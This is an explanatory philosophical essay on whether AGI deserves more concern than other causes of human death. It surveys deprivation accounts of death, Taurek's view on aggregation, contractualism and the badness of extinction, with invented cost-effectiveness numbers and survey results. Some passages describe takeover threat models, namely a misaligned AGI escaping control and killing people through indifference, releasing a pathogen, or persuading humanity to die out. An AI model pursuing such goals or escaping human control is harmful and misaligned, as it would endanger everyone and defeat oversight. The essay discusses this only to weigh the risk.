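# Does AGI deserve special concern among the ways humanity might die?

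## The argument that all deaths are equal, and where it can be resisted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds them. Some researchers think such systems could kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) recounts in *Extinction of the human species* that many leading technologists signed an open letter in 2023 calling the reduction of this risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". He adds that many other research leaders consider human extinction from AI highly unlikely.

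People already die of pandemics, wars and heart attacks, and a person who dies in an AI catastrophe loses no more than a person of the same age who dies of any of these. Some conclude that AGI deserves no special concern. Others reply that AGI may be more likely to kill people than the other causes, may leave no survivors, may be easier or harder to prevent, and may also save lives.

### What AGI is and how it might kill

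The word AGI has no settled meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by September 2026 OpenAI was describing AGI as arrived or close with the release of its Astra model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had arrived years earlier, with the first systems to master language. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, found that Astra only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster.

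Part of the confusion comes from conflating the range of tasks a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, in Musser's example, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. For a question about mass death, the level of ability matters at least as much as the range. The scenarios in which AI kills everyone mostly involve a system that plans better than people do and can act without them, so whether Astra counts as AGI has little bearing on how dangerous it is.

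ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might help a military crisis escalate. AI might advance fields such as biology faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Or people might lose control of a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Loss of control has the most direct link to extinction, because a system that remade the Earth's environment for its own purposes could kill people through mere indifference. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that industrial expansion under an all-powerful AI would end humanity if the AI had no motive for keeping people alive. But it adds that keeping them alive would slow the expansion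 only slightly, so a weak motive might be enough to spare them. It considers an AI that actively prefers to kill people unlikely, but too serious a possibility to ignore.

### The argument in four steps

In this section, "individual loss" means what a death takes from the person who dies, chiefly the further life they would have had. The case against singling out AGI is as follows.

1. A death costs the person who dies the same, whatever causes it.
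2. A catastrophe is as bad as the individual losses in it, added together.
3. So the cause of a catastrophe makes no difference to how bad it is.
4. So AGI deserves no special concern.

The essayist Nicholas Decker reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so extinction is only "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen" and becomes one risk among many. He grants that some safety work is worth doing, even for a person who cares only about their own welfare. But if he had to choose between stopping AI altogether and building AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, he would build it, because he sees no other plausible way to prevent death.

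The inevitability of death is a poor reason for ranking AGI with every other cause of death, because it would also imply that saving a life has no value. A surgeon who restarts a heart only postpones a death, which would be pointless if it didn't matter when people died. The four-step version of the argument avoids this problem because it is based on the years of life that a death takes away, and it is the version worth resisting.

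**Step 1** holds best between people of the same age and prospects. Heart disease mostly kills the old, while a hazard that kills everyone also kills infants, so its average victim loses more. The manner of death matters too, since starving for months after a nuclear war is worse for the victim than a death nobody sees coming. Both points qualify Step 1, but neither is a reason for special concern about AGI. An engineered virus that killed everyone would kill the same infants, and an AI could kill slowly or quickly.

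Decker challenges the premise in a different way. He holds that to die is simply to stop experiencing, and that nobody can mind being dead once they are dead. Oddly, Step 1 would still be true, since every cause of death would take the same thing from its victim, namely nothing. But then neither AGI nor pandemics nor heart attacks would deserve our concern, except for the fear and pain before death and the grief of those left behind. This is a serious drawback for anyone who only wanted to show that AGI deserves no more concern than other causes of death.

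### Whether a catastrophe is the sum of its deaths

Step 2 leaves more room for disagreement. One can deny that losses to separate people add up at all, as the philosopher John Taurek did. Or one can accept that they add up but hold that the total leaves something out, and extinction is relevant to this second objection.

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Forecasting surveys often set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors. Extinction would be hard to bring about because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a cause would have to reach people in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. There would then be no later generations, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, usually someone who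 already exists, so people who never exist lose nothing. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no existing person, for instance because good lives never happen.

The best-known impersonal view is totalism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in all the lives ever lived. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that totalism quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, and that it is much less clear what a person-affecting approach implies. Rejecting step 2 can also lower the stakes. Greaves notes that someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering may doubt that early extinction would be bad, and that some people think humans harm other species so much that an early end would be a net gain.

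If human extinction is worse than the individual deaths alone, it is worse whatever the cause, including a pandemic with no survivors. AGI then deserves special concern only if it is more likely than other hazards to kill everyone, or if what it leaves behind affects how bad the extinction is.

Greaves focuses mainly on a wider term, existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. She argues that extinction alone makes a poor definition, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. An early end would be the catastrophe. Some outcomes with survivors look similarly bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever returning, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to control the whole world permanently. Lasting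 disempowerment by AI, with people alive but no longer in charge of anything important, is another such outcome.

Greaves proposes to count as existential any event at least about as bad as premature extinction. She warns that this definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. So a defender of step 2 can use the term without accepting the ranking that usually comes with it.

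### From equal deaths to equal concern

Someone who accepts steps 1 and 2, and therefore step 3, can still reject step 4. Two deaths can be equally bad but differ in how probable they were, how many others would have died too, and how much they would have cost to prevent. People buy smoke alarms, for example, even though dying in a house fire may be no worse than being killed by lightning.

The gap can also weaken the case for special concern about AGI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. The disagreement there is about likelihood and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's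 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Invented numbers show how these quantities fit together. Take a world of 8 billion people and two hazards over the same period. Hazard A has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of them. Hazard B has a 0.5% chance of killing them all. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number killed:

- A: 0.05 × 800 million = 40 million
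- B: 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million

Personal risk, the chance that a given person dies of a given cause within the period, is also the same. A's catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would kill one in ten people, so if everyone is equally exposed, each person has a 0.5% chance of dying in it. B also gives each person a 0.5% chance of dying. A person who cared only about surviving the period would have no reason to fear one more than the other.

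Only Hazard B can end humanity. Hazard A, if it strikes, is a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a forecasting study that used a tenth within five years. Hazard A just reaches a tenth, while the influenza of 1918, which killed between 1% and 5% of the people alive, exceeded 10 million deaths but fell well short of a tenth.

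Now suppose that $1 billion would remove a tenth of A's risk but only a hundredth of B's. A's probability falls from 5% to 4.5%, and B's from 0.5% to 0.495%. The benefit of each effort comes from a single formula:

expected deaths averted = probability × number killed × share of the risk that the effort removes

- A: 0.05 × 800 million × 0.1 = 4 million
- B: 0.005 × 8 billion × 0.01 = 400,000

Spending on A averts ten times as many expected deaths per dollar, at $250 each instead of $2,500 for the other hazard. The two hazards have the same number of expected deaths but differ in the last term, which measures tractability, or how much a given amount of extra effort reduces a risk. Tractability often depends on neglectedness, or how little effort a risk already receives. The first billion dollars spent on a risk may remove a tenth of it, and the fiftieth billion almost none.

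Like the first two steps of the argument, the formula gives every death the same weight and adds the deaths up, so it leaves out any loss that only extinction brings. By the formula, a refuge that would keep 10,000 people alive through hazard B averts 50 expected deaths (0.005 × 10,000), which would hardly justify building it. Yet it might save humanity from extinction. A donor who rejects step 2 would have to count B's catastrophe as equal to 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people it kills, for the billion dollars to do as much good against B as against A. Someone who gives full weight to all future generations might well go higher, while someone with a person-affecting view may see no reason to go above 8 billion.

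Unlike stopping a pandemic, stopping AGI might also deprive people of cures, so any deaths that AGI would have prevented have to be subtracted from the number of lives saved by stopping it.

### Two senses of special concern

Step 4 is also ambiguous. Special concern for AGI could mean thinking an AI catastrophe is worse in kind than one with another cause and the same number of deaths, or it could mean giving AGI more money, talent and political attention than other hazards get. A person can do either without the other. Someone who thinks hazard B is worse in kind than hazard A may still send the next billion dollars to A if nothing useful can be done about B, while someone who sees no difference in kind would fund B first if that removed a larger share of the risk.

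The 2023 open letter is a claim about priorities. Its signatories put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them, and a person could consistently accept steps 1 to 3 and sign it. Decker moves from one sense to the other. He argues that extinction is nothing special and concludes that people should accept a substantial risk of it for the sake of AGI. That conclusion depends on his further belief that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent the deaths already coming to everyone. Whether all deaths are equal has no bearing on that belief, which is about what AGI can do.

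## The case that the cause makes no difference

### What a death takes

The claim that a death is equally bad for its victim whatever the cause needs an account of why death is bad for the victim. The usual one is the deprivation account, which Nagel (1970) defends in *Death*. Nagel argues that being dead has no unpleasant features, so if death is bad, it is because of the life it takes away. More life is better than less, other things equal, so Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82.

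The cause of death doesn't change how much life a person loses. A woman of thirty who would have lived to ninety loses sixty years, whether a virus, a warhead or an AGI kills her.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the dead. A living person hasn't died yet, and after death nobody is left to suffer the loss. Decker's remark that nobody can mind being dead is a modern version of this argument. Nagel replies with the case of an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He has everything he now wants and doesn't mind his condition, but most people would call it a terrible misfortune for the adult he was and could still have been. If that is right, something can be a misfortune for a person who doesn't feel it, or who no longer exists in the ordinary way.

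Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, objected that nobody is troubled by the eternity before their birth, so nobody should be troubled by the one after their death. Nagel answers that the years after a death are years the person would otherwise have lived. The same isn't true of the years before a birth, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else.

Suppose an AI killed everyone in the same instant, without pain or warning. On the deprivation account there would be 8 billion losses, most of them large, while on the Epicurean account it would be bad for nobody. An Epicurean can count the grief that follows an ordinary sudden death, but here nobody would be left to grieve. The Epicurean therefore has to say that the instant death of everyone is less bad than one fatal car crash. That is hard to accept, so the case against singling out AGI is stronger if it relies on the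 deprivation account.

That account also implies that only people who exist at some point can lose anything. Nagel points out that Beethoven may have regretted having no children, but his childlessness was no misfortune for the children he never had. By the same reasoning, extinction takes nothing from the people it prevents from being born.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, and being extinct, the state that follows, when no humans exist. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, everything bad about extinction lies in the process. A catastrophe gets worse as more people die, and stops getting worse when everyone is dead, because nobody is left to be worse off. If all deaths are equally bad, the last one adds as much as the first. "Extinction" is then a name for the largest possible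 death toll, and we can describe everything bad about it in the words we use for smaller disasters, such as pain, fear and lives cut short.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills no one but persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If its arguments were good and it coerced nobody, an equivalence theorist would have no objection. People who hold what Torres calls further-loss views would still think something terrible had happened, because they also count being extinct as bad.

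Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still holds that a violent extinction would be the worst catastrophe possible and that people struggle to feel how bad it would be. The difference between three and four deaths in a murder spree feels much larger than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though both are a difference of one death. An equivalence theorist can therefore care a great deal about an AI that kills everyone, but not more than about a virus that would kill as many people in the same way.

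Philosophers have reached this position from different starting points. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, argues that nobody would be harmed if everyone freely chose to have no children, so people have no obligation to keep humanity going.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that right and wrong depend on which principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two. On this view, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction without harming anyone alive against their will.

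Finneron-Burns's conclusion is about whether causing extinction would be wrong, while Narveson's duty rests on how good or bad the result would be. But both depend on leaving out people who might never exist. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges Finneron-Burns on this point, along with Johann Frick, who had argued similarly. If merely possible people can have claims on us, then the number of the dead no longer determines how wrong it is to cause extinction.

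### Whether anyone suffers the sum

An equivalence theorist still thinks that a million deaths are worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies even that. He imagines owning a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Most people would say he ought to save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks who they are worse for. The five deaths would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David. Nobody loses five lives, just as nobody in a crowd of people with mild headaches has a migraine. If he had no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty strangers instead of five.

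Taurek accepts that numbers matter for objects. In a fire he would rescue five valuable objects rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he doesn't value people that way. When a man loses an arm, Taurek cares about the loss to that man, which is no larger if four others lose an arm too. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (Sanders, 1988) argues against him that the numbers are always relevant and can sometimes be decisive. Sanders also applies the coin toss to a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion.

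If Taurek is right, the size of an AI catastrophe gives nobody a reason to work on preventing it instead of saving a single patient. His view goes beyond the four-step argument and also conflicts with it, because he denies step 2, the claim that individual losses add up.

In Taurek's cases, David and the five are separate people, and whoever gets the drug survives. Extinction, however, would kill the patient too. If it were certain to happen unless prevented, curing the patient instead would give him only a little more time, while everyone else would lose decades. Taurek compares losses one person at a time, and he allows that a big enough difference between two people's losses can settle whom to help. So even he could choose to prevent extinction without adding up different people's losses. The conflict returns when extinction is only possible, because the patient, if cured, would then have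 a good chance of living out his life.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) raises several objections to the argument. Taurek thinks David could keep the drug for himself if it were his, and infers that anyone else may give it to David. Parfit replies that David is permitted to save *himself*, and that this permission doesn't extend to a bystander who loses nothing either way.

Parfit also defends the idea of a sum. A person who endures fifty headaches suffers more than a person who endures one, and we can call this a greater sum of suffering even though nobody feels all fifty at once. Parfit asks, in effect, why a sum must be felt by one person if it doesn't have to be felt at one time. Taurek doesn't object to adding within a single life. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, finds it baffling that Taurek grants that more pleasure is better for one person but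 not that more happy lives are better.

Another of Parfit's objections applies directly to extinction. At times Taurek suggests that no outcome is simply worse than another, only worse for particular people. But he also seems to assume that, apart from special obligations, the only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it is worse. Together, these claims would imply that we have no moral reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everyone, such as the violent death of everyone alive. Parfit thinks Taurek would have to drop one of the claims. Parfit also denies that a coin toss is the best way to show equal concern. When we save the larger number, he writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

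Frances Kamm and Scanlon both try to show that the numbers count without assuming that anyone suffers the combined loss. Kamm argues that we can judge outcomes from an impersonal point of view. Notes for the course in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) illustrate this with two people, Jim and Joe. If Jim's headache goes away when Joe's begins, the outcome seems neither better nor worse overall. Similarly, it is worse if Joe and Ann both die than if only Joe dies, since it is worse for Ann and better for nobody. Joe's death is impersonally as bad as Jim's, so the deaths of Joe and Ann are worse than Jim's death, even though no one suffers both. Taurek would reject the claim that Joe's death and Jim's are equally bad in themselves, though he has no reason to prefer either.

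Scanlon imagines a rescuer who can save one of two people with equal claims, then adds a second person to one side. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the added person seems to have made no difference, and could complain that his life counted for nothing. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) argues similarly that even if extra victims don't make the loss greater, it is hard to see why their losses should count for nothing. A defender of Taurek can reply that the added person does count, because the coin gives him the same chance as everyone else. This reply may have some force when the groups are nearly equal. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* allows that tossing a coin might be right between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because the value of tossing it can outweigh saving one more person, but maintains that the numbers still count.

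Parfit's point about sums is the hardest to answer, because to accept it Taurek would only have to treat different people as he already treats different times. The case that the cause makes no difference requires extinction to be exactly as bad as the individual deaths added together. An equivalence view provides this without relying on Taurek.

### Claims based on each person's risk

A more moderate way to avoid adding up losses is ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy before its outcome is known. Nobody knows in advance who would die in a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, so we can ask how much a policy improves each person's own prospects and compare people one at a time. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that we should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where the strength of a claim depends on what the person can expect to gain. Frick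 (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offers it as a way to take into account how many people are affected without adding up their losses.

Taurek's essay describes a coast guard captain halfway between a large crowd at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people at the south. Taurek thinks the captain may well have a duty to go north if everyone, before knowing where they would be, would have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group. That policy would have given each of them the best chance of survival. But people who live permanently in the south would have no such reason to agree.

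The same method can rank the two invented hazards, A with a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and B with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. If everyone is equally exposed, spending $1 billion on A lowers each person's risk from 0.5% to 0.45%, so each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved by the money. Spending it on B lowers the risk to 0.495%, a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved. Each person's claim to the spending on A is therefore ten times stronger than their claim to the spending on B. If the money removed the same share of both risks, the claims would be equal, and B's ability to end humanity wouldn't make the claim to spending on B any stronger.

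The result changes if A threatens only one region. Suppose the 800 million people it would kill all live there, so each has a 5% risk and everyone else has none. Removing a tenth of A's risk now gives each of them a 1 in 200 chance of being saved, while removing a tenth of B's risk gives everyone on Earth a 1 in 2,000 chance. Either reduction saves an expected 4 million lives, but the people in the region have stronger claims. When a hazard threatens everyone, each person's claim is weaker, so on this view the hazard can matter less than a regional nuclear war with the same expected deaths.

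Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the idea to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that would almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. The research would halve that risk, so it would save 50 people in expectation, but each citizen would get only a 1 in 2 million chance of being saved. If we compare people one at a time, each of the ten patients has a vastly stronger claim to Arthur's help than any citizen does.

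Some theories allow weaker claims to add up if they are close enough in strength to the competing claim. Curran's example is ten people facing quadriplegia and one facing death. A 1 in 2 million chance of avoiding death is too weak a claim to add up in this way. Curran uses this case to represent efforts that barely change any future person's prospects, as part of an argument against longtermism, the view that we should focus on improving the very far future. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, had already singled out efforts to prevent catastrophes as a source of these extremely weak claims.

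One could instead judge claims ex post, by the chance that someone will be harmed, whoever it turns out to be. Curran argues that the case for the research is still weak on this view. Suppose a faulty medicine gives 100 million people separate one-in-a-million risks of death. About 100 of them will die, and halving the risk will almost certainly save some of them. In the AI case, all 100 million live or die together, so the research will almost certainly save nobody. The expected deaths are the same, but the claims of the medicine's victims are close to full strength, while those of the AI's victims are still tiny. On this view, a catastrophe can deserve less concern than the same expected number of ordinary deaths.

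The argument depends heavily on Arthur's numbers. People who worry about AGI usually think the risk is far higher than one in a million. If AI gave each living person a 1% chance of dying and a programme removed a tenth of that risk, each person would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, a claim 2,000 times stronger than the one in Curran's case.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the method has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging risks ex post instead. A refuge from hazard B shows one difficulty. If organisers planned to fill its 10,000 places by a worldwide lottery, each person would have 1 chance in 160 million of being saved by it. If they named the occupants first, each occupant would have 1 chance in 200. The refuge would save the same number of people either way, but naming the occupants would make each one's claim 800,000 times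 stronger. Judging ex post avoids this, but it makes aviation and bridge building hard to permit, because someone will almost certainly die eventually.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk given what people know. These could differ greatly for AGI, because much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about how the systems will behave. If a system was in fact bound to kill everyone, each person might have a full-strength complaint against launching it, even if the best estimate of the risk beforehand had been 1%.

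### Whether the manner of death singles out AGI

An AI catastrophe would not differ from other catastrophes in whom it killed or how they died. A superintelligence might release a pathogen or destroy the systems that supply food, and people would then die much as they would in a pandemic or after a nuclear war.

Torres also proposes the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis", which holds that going extinct may cause suffering that smaller disasters don't. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but they couldn't truthfully say that if humanity were going extinct. They might despair at knowing that everyone they love will die and that nobody will carry on anything they cared about. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value if they knew humanity was about to end.

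An equivalence theorist can count all of this, since it happens to people who exist. But the despair depends on what people believe and how long they believe it. A superintelligence that struck without warning would cause none, while a slow pandemic, like the plague in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, might cause a great deal. A catastrophe that people wrongly took for the end of humanity would cause the same despair. So if the thesis supports special concern about any causes, it is about slow and visible ones, which may or may not include AI.

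Whether a death is also a wrong makes a bigger difference. Taurek would let the five strangers die without thinking he had wronged them, but he says they would be murderers if they attacked David for his drug. David would lose the same life if he died without being wronged. A heart attack wrongs nobody, and neither does a natural pandemic, unless someone neglected a duty to prevent it. Nuclear war and the deliberate release of an engineered virus are killings. In an AI catastrophe, the makers of a misaligned system would probably not have meant to kill anyone, so their wrong would be recklessness or negligence, unless the system itself could do wrong. This is a reason to treat deaths from AI differently from heart attacks, but not to put them above deaths from nuclear war, where somebody launches the missiles on purpose.

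The lack of consent also gives little reason to single out AGI. People who build AGI expose everyone to a risk that almost nobody has agreed to, but so do governments that keep nuclear arsenals and laboratories that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. A contractualist who judges risks ex ante might permit such a risk if every person could expect to gain from it overall, so consent to AGI depends partly on its benefits.

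AGI may still deserve special concern from the companies building it. They are creating a risk, and most people think the duty not to endanger others is stronger than the duty to rescue them from dangers they already face. So an AI company could have a duty about AGI that it doesn't have about heart disease, just as a virology laboratory has one about its viruses. A donor who did nothing to create either risk has no such reason to prioritize one over the other.

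### Concern in proportion to risk

If deaths are all that matter, concern about a hazard should depend on how likely it is to kill a given person and how much of that risk further effort would remove. AGI could easily come first by this standard, so the argument doesn't imply that AGI should get little attention.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a young woman has a 2% chance of dying of heart disease over the next twenty years and a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the heart risk or a tenth of the AI risk. Heart research would lower her chance of dying by 0.02 percentage points and AI safety work would lower it by 0.1, so she would gain five times as much from AI safety. An older man with a 20% risk of dying of heart disease would gain 0.2 points from heart research and the same 0.1 from AI safety, so he should prefer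 heart research. If we also count years of life, her claim becomes stronger relative to his, because she has more years to lose. The answers would hardly change if the AI catastrophe were certain to leave a million survivors.

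## The case that extinction is worse than the deaths in it

Near the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He takes it as given that each is worse than the one before, and asks whether the gap is bigger between the first and second or between the second and third. He expects most people to choose the gap between the first and second, but he thinks the other is much bigger.

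If only deaths counted, Parfit would be badly wrong. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and killing everyone adds another 80 million, so the first gap is 99 times the second. He must be counting some loss that comes only when the last survivors die. His claim also depends on the 80 million survivors being able to rebuild. If they couldn't, the 99% war would already have caused most of that further loss.

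### Lives that never happen

The most obvious further loss is the people who would have lived later. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) argued in an essay on nuclear deterrence that ensuring future generations exist is of the utmost moral importance.

Extinction could prevent a great many future lives. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion), which he considers conservative. A population of one billion would reach that number if it lasted for a billion years and each person lived for a century. The estimate leaves out any settlement of space.

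If each missing life counted as much as a death, Parfit's second gap would be over a million times the first. Matthew Rendall, who defends an impersonal theory, cites a similar estimate. But the second gap would already be larger if extinction prevented more than 7.84 billion lives, about the number of people alive now. Even if a missing life counted for only a thousandth of a death, less than a thousandth of Bostrom's total would be enough.

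This argument requires an impersonal view. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reviews several such views. Totalism counts every extra life worth living as an improvement. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed threshold from each person's lifetime welfare before summing, so a life worth living but below the threshold makes the outcome worse. Ten million billion drab lives that are still worth living would therefore be enormously good under totalism but could be very bad under a critical-level theory.

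Both kinds of theory also count bad lives, including those of animals. American farms raised nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and Mogensen reports that many people think such lives aren't worth living. Humans also reduce the number of wild animals, which is a loss if those animals mostly have good lives and a gain if they mostly suffer. Anyone who appeals to the lives extinction would prevent is therefore assuming that the future would contain more good than bad. Parfit said only that our descendants might make the future very good.

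### Projects, achievements and humanity itself

Extinction also ends things that people care about now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines a person who will live a full life but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler still expects her to be dismayed and to see little point in much of what she does. For example, she would have no reason to look for a cancer cure that is decades away, because there would be no patients to treat.

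An equivalence view already counts dismay of this kind. One can also say that it is bad for her if her work comes to nothing, even if she never finds out. A person-affecting view allows this, given Nagel's point that people can suffer misfortunes they don't feel. The same could apply to the dead, such as people who founded hospitals for later generations. Of the grounds considered here, only this one doesn't require an impersonal view.

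It is also limited in size, because it depends on how many people have such projects, not on how many could live in future. A war that killed 99% of humanity would end many projects, along with whole languages and countries. A surviving biologist could still continue a dead colleague's work from their notes, but extinction would leave nobody to finish anything. So the last 80 million deaths matter more than the same number of earlier ones, but it is hard to see how they could matter more than the other 7.92 billion.

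Parfit also argues in his book that extinction would prevent the greatest achievements in art and science, which he thought would come in future centuries. Mogensen doubts that more achievement is always better. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*, even though his later films have merit. If the average level of achievement is what counts, the prospect of a long and comfortable decline could be a reason for humanity to end sooner.

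Johann Frick values humanity for its own sake, because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. He thinks we should want to preserve humanity much as we would a great painting, and not because more people would mean more value. Mogensen thinks this explains why many people want humanity to continue indefinitely without wanting the population at any one time to be as large as possible.

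As far as anyone knows, humans are the only beings who can ask what they owe to others and act on the answer. Extinction, unlike a war with survivors, may leave no such beings. Mogensen adds that our present values are no doubt mistaken in various ways but might still be a better starting point for a good future than indifferent nature or the values of a successor species. The argument would be weaker if moral agents existed elsewhere in the universe.

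The arguments from achievement and from humanity's own value both rely on an impersonal view, on which a loss can be bad even if it is worse for no existing person. But neither relies on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better.

One can also doubt that humanity deserves to be valued like a great painting. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen points out that people who want to preserve valuable things should also want to preserve other species. Over the last 500 years, human activity has caused mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to die out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions.

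### Whether other people agree with Parfit

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They recruited 1,251 people in Britain and divided them at random into five groups. The control group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Of the 257 people in this group, 213 ranked the outcomes in the expected order and were then asked which difference in badness was greater. Only 50 of them, or 23%, chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying over the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

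The other groups read different versions:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** the text asks people to consider the long-term consequences, and adds that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% but not from extinction.
- **Good future:** unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

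The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and good-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
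|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. The zebra and reminder results fit this conclusion. The sterilisation result is less certain, because the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant among the Americans.

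Some of the disagreement with Parfit may be about facts. The control version doesn't mention recovery, so a person who thought civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people could choose the first gap for reasons Parfit would accept. In the good-future version, people read that the future will be wonderful, and most agreed that losing it would be worse than billions of deaths. But they may not expect such a future. In a separate American survey by the same team, people on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The good-future version also mentions the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell whether people were moved by the missing lives or by these other losses.

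The same team ran the replications with American and Oxford samples. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked different questions in the United States and China. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within a century would be bad. Americans most strongly supported three reasons: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two are losses beyond the deaths themselves. When Americans ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority.

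### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Surveys can't settle whether it is a loss if future people never exist. McMahan argues that it is, using Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns welfare levels to the two outcomes. Without the pill, existing people have a welfare of 8 and a large future population has 10. With the pill, existing people have 10 and nobody comes after them. Everyone who takes the pill gains, so if taking it makes things worse, they can't be the reason. McMahan concludes that the reason must be the people who will never exist, who matter for their own sakes.

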